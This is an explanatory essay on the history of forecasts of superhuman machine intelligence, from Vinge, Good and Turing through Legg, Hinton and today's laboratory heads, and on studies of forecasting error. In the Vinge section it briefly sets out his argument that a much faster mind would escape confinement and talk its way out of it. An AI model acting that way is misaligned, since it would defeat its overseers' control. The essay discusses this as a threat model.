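# Forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence, and the concern that it might be only twenty years away

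## What is being forecast, and where the worry about twenty years comes from

Forecasts of superhuman machine intelligence estimate when people will build machines that outdo them at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, based on personal judgement, polls of experts, comparisons between computers and the brain, growth curves, or tests of working AI systems. Much of the discussion goes back to Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, prepared the paper for a NASA symposium that March. He thought such machines were close, and this bothered him.

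Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways of getting there. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. The interface between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Having several routes gave him confidence, since if one failed the others would still be open. His forecast also covers enhanced humans, so a person with a sufficiently good brain implant would satisfy it. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI.

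Vinge based the date mainly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades and on which the first three routes depend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that if the brain had far more computing power than most of his colleagues supposed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge.

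Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "the Singularity", a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, however fast, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

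Vinge mentioned twenty years at the end of this part of the paper. He had just asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the Singularity arrived, and had answered that he could offer only analogies, the closest being the rise of humankind among the animals. He added that, for all his technological optimism, he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable regarding these events "from one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". Twenty is a round number within his forecast window, not a separate forecast. At this point in the paper, he was uncomfortable because he did not know what would happen, and he had not yet said that the outcome would be bad.

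Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He also argued that physical confinement would fail against a mind that thinks much faster than its keepers, and that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals. Human extinction was one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. But because people would start the process, he thought they had some freedom to choose its initial conditions, although it might not be clear which ones to choose. Vinge did not explain how this relates to the date, but twenty years might be too short to work out the right conditions, while a thousand would be long enough.

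### The forecast since 1993

Vinge repeated his forecast several times and never changed the dates. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (2013), he called the range still reasonable. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he said that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon. In *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he reversed the twenty-years remark, saying that the event would be no big deal if it were a million years away. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a conference talk that July, he reported that friends kept asking him whether the world was on schedule. He answered yes, again on the condition that no catastrophe intervened.

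Calling the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" is a weaker claim than calling it likely. It ranks the Singularity above other futures in which nothing terrible happens, but leaves open how probable such futures are as a group. The later statements therefore keep the dates given in 1993 but hedge on whether the Singularity will happen.

The thirty years in the original abstract ended in 2023. The forecast window runs until 2030, and some people now say that the event has already happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Shivam, *AI singularity explained*), and Elon Musk posted much the same that month. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. His speech, published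 in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), quotes Vinge's paper. His evidence is that AI systems now write much of the software at his company and have begun to contribute to mathematics and biology, and he expects science as a whole to speed up as a result.

Vinge meant something else by the singularity, the existence of an intelligence greater than human. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose view Shivam also reports, denied that anyone had reached the threshold and pointed out that Altman did not expect AI to be doing a large share of his company's research before March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, went through several definitions of the word and found that none had been met. Some of his evidence is weak (renewed hiring by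 employers is little guide to what the best machines can do), but the sceptics are right so far about the singularity in Vinge's sense. Clark's examples concern the speed of progress and particular fields, and do not show that any machine surpasses people in all fields.

### Good's argument

The idea that makes the forecast dramatic predates Vinge's paper and came from the British statistician Irving John Good, who developed it in stages. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

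Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the steps in more detail. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, one could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for all this was 1978.

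*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the most widely quoted version of the argument, which can be laid out in the following steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
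4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, because a machine that is better than everyone at everything is also better at engineering. The third is less secure. A machine that designs better than people do can presumably build something better than people could, but not necessarily something better than itself. The fourth step also requires the improvements to keep coming, and to come fast. If each improvement is harder to make than the last, the gains may shrink until the process levels off.

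Good and Vinge both recognised that machines might never reach superhuman intelligence. In 1962 Good allowed that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, which would leave people with devices that are "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and that translate languages and write music and poetry, mostly without inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. In his notes of 2003, Vinge considered the strongest argument against the Singularity to be that people might get the hardware and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He half-seriously proposed a law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware it runs on. Under such a law, every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount, so a millionfold improvement adds only six times that amount.

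Good's argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists and concerns what follows, so it can't be used to predict when the first one will arrive. Good relied on judgement for that. He believed that the first such machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a sound guess about the direction AI research eventually took. His guess about the date was worse. In the passage that Vinge later quoted, he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge would have liked the machine to come later, but Good wanted it soon, and his paper opens with the statement that the survival of man depends on its early construction.

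### Human-level and superhuman machines

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. "Superhuman intelligence" usually means the same thing, and Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" means nearly the same. Many of the best-known forecasts are only for human-level intelligence, but readers often mistake them for forecasts of superintelligence.

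Vinge divided the superhuman into two kinds. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs faster. His example was a mind running at a million times human speed, which would do a year of thinking in about half a minute, and he expected it to talk its way out of any confinement for that reason. Strong superhumanity is a mind of better quality, though he admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that would be like. He suspected that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

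The distinction between weak and strong superhumanity affects how far apart the two forecasts are. Engineers with a human-level program could make it weakly superhuman just by running it on faster computers. Strong superhumanity would take new ideas, and nobody knows how many. The passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence is called "takeoff". In his 2003 notes, Vinge called a takeoff hard if it takes a few hundred hours and soft if it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Other writers also count a takeoff of some months as hard. Vinge thought planning and careful experiment would be much more feasible in a soft takeoff. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states.

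He leaned towards expecting a short transition from human-level to superhuman intelligence. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted by Elon University, he said that once machines are as smart as humans, it is "only a small leap" to imagine smarter ones soon afterwards. In the 2008 article, in a section reproduced by Gizmodo, he gave two reasons for thinking a hard takeoff possible: malicious software such as the Slammer worm can spread extremely fast, and early humans could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. Neither is strong evidence. A worm copies itself without becoming more intelligent, and the human case is a single precedent that took far longer than a few hundred hours.

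Later writers have separated the two predictions. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen splits Vinge's story into separate propositions. The first is that people will build computers at least as intelligent as humans at some time, say within a hundred years, and the second is that those computers will be able to increase their own intelligence rapidly and repeatedly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise defend, as separate claims, a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. One can accept the first claim and reject the second. The date of superhuman intelligence is the date of human-level intelligence plus the length of the takeoff, and evidence for one of those two terms is little help in estimating the other.

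### How to read a forecast

Forecasters state their expectations in several forms, which are not interchangeable. Good gave a single date, 1978, which is easy to remember and refute but doesn't show how sure he was. Vinge gave a window, 2005 to 2030, which is better, but his phrase for dates outside it, "I'll be surprised", doesn't specify a probability. A reader who takes it to mean a 10% chance on either side will give the window 80%, and another reader could fairly choose 60% or 95%.

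A third form is the median date, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The fourth is a probability by a given year. Good's 1965 statement is a rough example, giving a probability of more than 50% by the end of 2000, which implies a median date in the twentieth century. The century ended without the machine, which counts against his forecast, but only mildly if he meant 55% and heavily if he meant 95%. A forecast may also be conditional. A median date "if it happens at all", or "if no catastrophe intervenes", will be earlier than a median that counts the futures in which the machine never arrives.

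The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened, but people often read it as the date before which nothing will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving in the next twenty years, a 40% chance in the thirty years after that, and a 30% chance in the following fifty, with the remaining 20% on "later or never". Her median is fifty years away, which is consistent with her 10% chance of arrival within twenty.

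The 10% can't be worked out from the median, so anyone who cares about the next two decades has to ask forecasters about them directly. A second forecaster with the same median of fifty years, who thinks the chance is the same every year, must give about 24% to the first twenty. A third with that median might give those twenty years no chance at all.

The same tickets show how much the chances of superhuman machines depend on the length of takeoff. The table gives the first forecaster's chances for human-level machines, and the resulting chances for superhuman machines under two assumptions about how long takeoff lasts.

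| Years from now | Human-level machine | Superhuman machine, if takeoff lasts hours | Superhuman machine, if takeoff lasts thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 62% |

The forecasts for human-level and superhuman machines coincide if the takeoff lasts hours. But a thirty-year takeoff moves the median for superhuman machines out to eighty years and removes the chance of their arriving within twenty, even though the forecast for human-level machines is unchanged.

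Her median will also move as time passes. If no human-level machine has appeared after twenty years, she throws away the first 10 tickets. The halfway point among the remaining 90 is about fifty-eight years from the original starting date instead of fifty, even though she has learned only that the machine has not arrived yet.

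## What individual researchers predicted, from Turing to the heads of today's laboratories

Good and Vinge relied mostly on their own judgement for their dates, as did most of the researchers whose forecasts became famous. They considered the state of the field and what was still missing, then named a number of years, without a formula that anyone else could rerun. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, accept that judgement developed over years of work may be the best tool available in such a difficult field. But they conclude from earlier research on expertise that experts are bad at judging dates for AI. Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, whereas a researcher who names a date fifty years away usually never finds out.

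### Turing's two dates

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play this "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the computer after five minutes of questioning.

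Turing supported his fifty-year forecast with a calculation. He thought that a billion digits would be enough, that engineers would supply the hardware, and that the main problem was to write the program. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 billion. This counts only the time spent writing and assumes that the sixty people already know what to write. Turing wanted a faster method, and suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it.

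His second date comes from a BBC radio discussion of January 1952, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The mathematician Max Newman raised the prospect of a machine that would stand a chance with "no questions barred", and Turing said this was "at least 100 years" away. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts the exchange and calls it a myth that he expected a machine to pass his test around the year 2000. The two dates are consistent because Turing expected a machine to manage five minutes with an average interrogator by 2000, but an unrestricted examination no earlier than 2052.

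No program managed the five-minute version in 2000. In 2014 newspapers reported that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed, but IEEE Spectrum rejects that claim as hype. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with a person and a machine side by side. After five minutes, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. That easily beat Turing's threshold, about twenty-five years later than he predicted. His storage estimate was further off, since Llama 3.1, a Meta model that also did well in the experiment, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and takes up several thousand times his billion digits.

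### Simon, Minsky and the 1960s

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon gave artificial intelligence its name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call this forecast wildly inaccurate, but add that it would have seemed the most reliable one available at the time, since the forecasters knew more about the subject than anybody else.

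Herbert Simon had better evidence, because he had helped build a working program. The Logic Theorist, which he created with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, could by 1956 prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In a talk published in 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, about forty years later. Simon made his broadest forecast in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He reprinted it in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), so the deadline was 1980 or 1985, depending on the printing. Machines could not do this by either date. The target was very demanding, since "any work" includes physical work and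 goes beyond the usual meaning of human-level intelligence.

Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, his forecast had failed by the late 1990s. In *Life* magazine in November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him making a more extreme forecast, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years and would then educate itself to genius level within months. Minsky disputed the quotation, but critics of AI still cite it as his. The 1967 forecast is safer evidence because he wrote it himself.

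### Why early success misled them

In about ten years, computers had gone from nothing to proving theorems, playing draughts and solving algebra problems, all of which people consider hard. These forecasters inferred that if one decade had covered a good part of the distance, another one or two should cover the rest. This inference holds only if the solved problems are a known fraction of the whole and the remaining ones are solved at the same rate.

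The rate did not hold, because of how the programs worked. The Logic Theorist and the early chess programs searched through possible sequences of steps. If there are ten options at each step, a six-step proof is one of a million possible sequences, and a twelve-step proof is one of a million million. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further. Rules of thumb help a great deal by reducing the number of options worth trying, but the total still multiplies with every step. As a result, a program can do very well on short problems and make almost no progress on problems twice as long.

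Researchers knew from the start that computing time was a problem. In a 1952 broadcast, Newman said he could write a routine in an hour or two that would analyse the whole of chess, but that it would take billions of years to run. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this question of time.

Proving theorems and playing board games are unusual intellectual tasks because the rules are complete, the goal is clear and few facts about the world are needed. Following a children's story takes a great deal of ordinary knowledge that nobody had written down, and recognising a cup on a cluttered table takes abilities that people use without noticing. Researchers had begun with the tasks that suited their machines, so their successes were not a fair sample, and they could not judge what fraction of the work remained from what people find difficult.

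The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this criticism at the time, comparing the claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and reports that he is getting closer to the moon. A reader in 1965 who went by credentials would have believed the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, but Armstrong and colleagues call his work very prescient. They find this awkward because the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any reasonable measure.

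Some later forecasters were more cautious. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 1985 estimate by Ray Solomonoff, who had been at Dartmouth. He allowed between one and fifty years for a general theory of intelligence, and another ten or fifteen for a machine close to human ability in some technical professions. That gives a range of 1996 to 2050, which is honest but too wide to be much help in planning. Others were still confident. In 2007 Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who was trying to build such a machine, predicted it would take less than ten years and probably less than five. He thought other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes, but ten years later he had not found an easier one.

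### Legg's date

The individual forecast that has held up best so far is Shane Legg's, made before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) quotes from Legg's blog post of December 2009, in which he put human-level AI at around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. He told TIME that he had first arrived at 2028 several years earlier.

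He gave more reasons for his prediction than most. He expected computers performing 10^18 operations a second to be common by 2020, after which the main obstacle would probably be finding the right algorithms rather than computing power. He thought neuroscience had already supplied part of the answer, because the brain seemed to contain a system for reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that resembled methods computer scientists already used. He considered the cortex harder and doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to be useful, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something powerful enough to do its job.

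Al Fin, the blogger who reported all this, objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic. He argued that anyone trying to reach it with algorithms would have no working example to copy, and that such projects usually take longer. Later results weakened this objection. By 2019 researchers were training large neural networks that predicted text and images with a skill few people had expected, whether or not the brain worked the same way. Legg was right about the kind of thing that would arrive and roughly when, but wrong about the method, since the networks that succeeded mostly used a design called the transformer, which did not yet exist in 2009. The hardware also came a little late. The first publicly confirmed machine of that speed appeared in 2022, and such machines are still rare.

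In 2011 Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028, with 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050, barring a global catastrophe. The later end of his range had moved back, since in 2009 he had left only about 5% for the years after 2036. He also predicted that within eight years he would see an impressive "proto-AGI", a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means human-level AI.) By the end of 2019 there were separate systems for each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that captioned pictures, held conversations and moved a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

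Legg restated the forecast in December 2025 on the Google DeepMind podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives a 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. "Full AGI", which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Under his test for minimal AGI, a system has to pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings have to search for a weak spot for months without finding one.

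He has kept the same year for over two decades, which is rare. But he now applies it to the lower of two standards, a distinction he had not made in 2009. For readers who took "human-level" in the old forecast to include the work of the best scientists, the date is now between 2031 and 2034.

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told CBS News in March 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in twenty to fifty years, but now thought it might be twenty years or less. That May, just after leaving Google, he wrote on Twitter that he predicted five to twenty years (2028 to 2043), "but without much confidence".

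Hinton had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains. Thousands of copies of the same network can each study different material and then share what they have learned by exchanging connection strengths, whereas people must explain things in words. He also noted that the largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain, yet knew far more facts than any person. These are good reasons to give up the old belief that machines must be far behind, but they don't imply a particular number of years, and Hinton did not claim that they did.

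One of Hinton's earlier forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or possibly ten. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with unusual cases. Like Simon, though on a smaller scale, Hinton had mistaken progress on the most visible part of a job for progress on the whole job.

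### What the heads of laboratories expect

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. NDTV's *AI Surpassing Humans Debate Heats Up As Google AI Boss Tightens Timeline* reported that after Google's developer conference in May 2026 he expected it by 2029 or 2030. That August he told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, in an interview summarised in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He changed his forecast partly because of progress in agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks without supervision.

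Hassabis uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he also proposes an "Einstein Test", which he has described elsewhere as whether a system that knew only the physics of about 1911 could arrive at general relativity. This standard resembles Legg's full AGI more than his minimal AGI. In December 2025 the two founders roughly agreed, since Legg's forecast of 2031 to 2034 fell inside the range Hassabis gave. Eight months later, Hassabis expected AGI by his more demanding standard at about the time Legg had predicted for minimal AGI.

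Altman uses a higher target, superintelligence. In a 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he thought it possible in "a few thousand days", and three thousand days from then would end in December 2032. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* also reports his evidence that an OpenAI model had solved seven out of ten research-level mathematics problems with no published proof, and that other models had produced new results in theoretical physics.

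The problems are far harder than those in *Principia*, but a forecast based on them repeats part of Simon's inference, because it again relies on mathematics, a field with exact rules and checkable answers. Altman's case is stronger than Simon's in one respect, because models of the kind he was describing also write software, summarise reports and hold conversations, while the Logic Theorist could only do logic. Altman added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. That could happen without superintelligence if there were enough machines of ordinary ability.

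Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting weeks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he wrote that it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. He cites the steady improvement of AI systems over many years and their growing share of the programming at Anthropic. "As early as 2026" gives the near end of a range without a median, so Amodei will not have been wrong if the year ends without such a system, though readers often forget this qualification.

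Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, according to NDTV. Those two years have passed, and the forecast was wrong.

### The sceptics

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He argued that present systems do not keep learning from experience as people do, and that they still handle computers and images clumsily. He considered these problems solvable but hard.

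He had learned from his experience with cars how long the last part of a job can take. A car that drives correctly 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but getting to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. On this view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time may be only a quarter or a fifth of the way to a reliable product.

Hassabis largely agrees with Karpathy about what is missing. In an April 2026 interview, he named continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide. The two therefore disagree mostly about how long those problems will take to solve. Hassabis expects two or three years and Karpathy ten, and neither has offered a calculation. Karpathy was also speaking ten months before Hassabis's latest forecast, when Hassabis still expected a wait of several years.

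| Forecaster | When | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | A system that does any economically valuable task as well as a person | About 2035 |
| Legg | December 2025 | An agent that does the cognitive tasks most people do | 50% by 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2026 | A system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Possibly 2027, possibly much later |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early superintelligence | Possibly 2028 |
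| Hassabis | August 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disputes how researchers will reach AGI more than when. Hindustan Times reports that at the summit in India, both he and Hassabis questioned whether current architectures could get there. LeCun argues that a machine trained mainly to predict text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan in it. If he is right, progress will stall until researchers develop something different, and we can infer little from the recent pace about when they will. But companies keep changing their systems, and someone could add what he thinks is missing without starting again.

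Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the supply of original training data is shrinking as AI-generated material spreads. Musk had already said that AI companies used up the sum of human knowledge in 2024. If Musk is right, the shortage has not stopped progress, because the results that Altman and Hassabis cite came later.

In late 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing long programs without bugs. The bet has more than a year to run. Its result will be more conclusive than most arguments about the word AGI, because the two men agreed on the tasks in advance.

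### What each side has to gain

Laboratory heads need very large sums of money, and investors pay more for a company that may be two years from AGI than for one that may be twenty years away. A near date also attracts staff and gets the attention of governments. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the subject more seriously. A forecast that also serves as a warning may still be sincere, but it is hard to tell how much of its urgency is for effect.

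Hassabis had the same reasons to sound optimistic in December as in August, so they can't easily explain why he moved his date by several years within eight months. He may have seen new evidence, including his company's unreleased models, or he may have followed his rivals.

The sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to today's language models, and investors are more likely to fund it if they believe those models are a dead end. Marcus has criticised deep learning for many years in books and a newsletter, and changing his mind would damage his reputation. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he began issuing warnings, so he has less money at stake than the others, although he may also be reluctant to take back a famous warning.

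## What past forecasts got wrong, and whether the date always recedes

Forecasters look foolish if judged by Simon and Minsky and wise if judged by Legg, so it is fairer to collect every forecast that can be found and look for patterns in the whole set. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did the collecting for the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level machine intelligence. Some of their conclusions have held up, but one of the main ones came from a misread spreadsheet.

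### Ninety-five forecasts

The forecasts came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date. If a forecaster had named a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and the median answer from a group of experts. A few people had dated only superintelligence, or only something short of human-level AI, and he did not adjust those dates because there were about as many of each. He had to use judgement for vague phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint fifteen years ahead or a deadline thirty years ahead.

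These choices affect the results. The midpoint rule turns Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, twenty-four years after he wrote, although his abstract gives thirty years. The rule also treats someone unsure enough to say "ten to thirty years" the same as someone certain of twenty.

The forecasts were often fifty years apart, and seven gave dates beyond 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that the forecasters were not good at this task. They were right, because when two forecasts differ by fifty years, at least one must be wrong by twenty-five years or more.

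The most popular answer was about twenty years. Of the 62 forecasts that the paper attributes to experts, 21 (34%) predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). If people had spread their answers evenly over the next fifty years, only 20% would have fallen in that ten-year range.

Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, most of them made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding for the field collapsed. They had put AI about as many years ahead as the other forecasts did, and Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer forecasts might well have the same faults. The comparison is weaker than it looks because there were only fifteen failures, and these could not include the most cautious forecasts. A forecast made in 1970 that put AI a hundred years ahead, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

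Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results before they looked at the data. They distinguish "grind", which takes money and steady work, from "insight", which requires a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games come out late, but not absurdly late, even though making them takes much creative work. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting insights. Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an article for MIRI, gives an example from mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, reportedly told an audience that they would probably all live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof of a result about powers of the square root of two. He had the order backwards. Mathematicians proved the result about powers within a few years and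 Fermat's last theorem in 1994, while the Riemann hypothesis remained open.

Forecasters who expect AI to come from steady progress alone, such as computers reaching a certain speed, have to show that no new insight is also needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this step.

### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical patterns of dates, and they saw no sign that expertise improved forecasts of this kind. Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, showed that they had not compared experts with non-experts at all.

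Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, including one headed "expert authority". That label applied to 62 forecasts and not to the other 33, which matches the 2012 paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was based on an error.

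The "expert" label seems to have covered forecasts by experts who relied on their own intuition and gave no further reasons, and forecasts by non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who supported his date with a model or an argument therefore counted as a "non-expert". Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who had quoted Minsky, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, did not. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because they had made several forecasts and had not always given reasons. Grace remarks that this overlap makes the similarity between the two groups' predictions less surprising. The duplicates made up only a little over a tenth of the data, though, so they don't explain all of the similarity.

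Armstrong then redid the analysis, sorting the forecasters into four groups by occupation. In the table, "AGI researchers" are those trying to build human-level machines, unlike most AI researchers, who work on narrower problems.

| Group | Share of forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
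| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but thought that every group except "everyone else" tended to choose 10 to 25 years more often than other dates. The tendency is strong among AGI researchers and futurists but slight among other AI researchers, who made almost as many forecasts beyond 75 years as between 10 and 25.

The claim that experts predict no differently from other people is no longer supported, and these figures suggest it was false. This doesn't show that experts are more accurate, because two groups can predict different dates and both be wrong. The scatter in the dates and the preference for about twenty years did not depend on the faulty column, so those two findings still hold. So does the argument that the task gives experts little chance to learn from their mistakes.

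### Just in time for the forecaster

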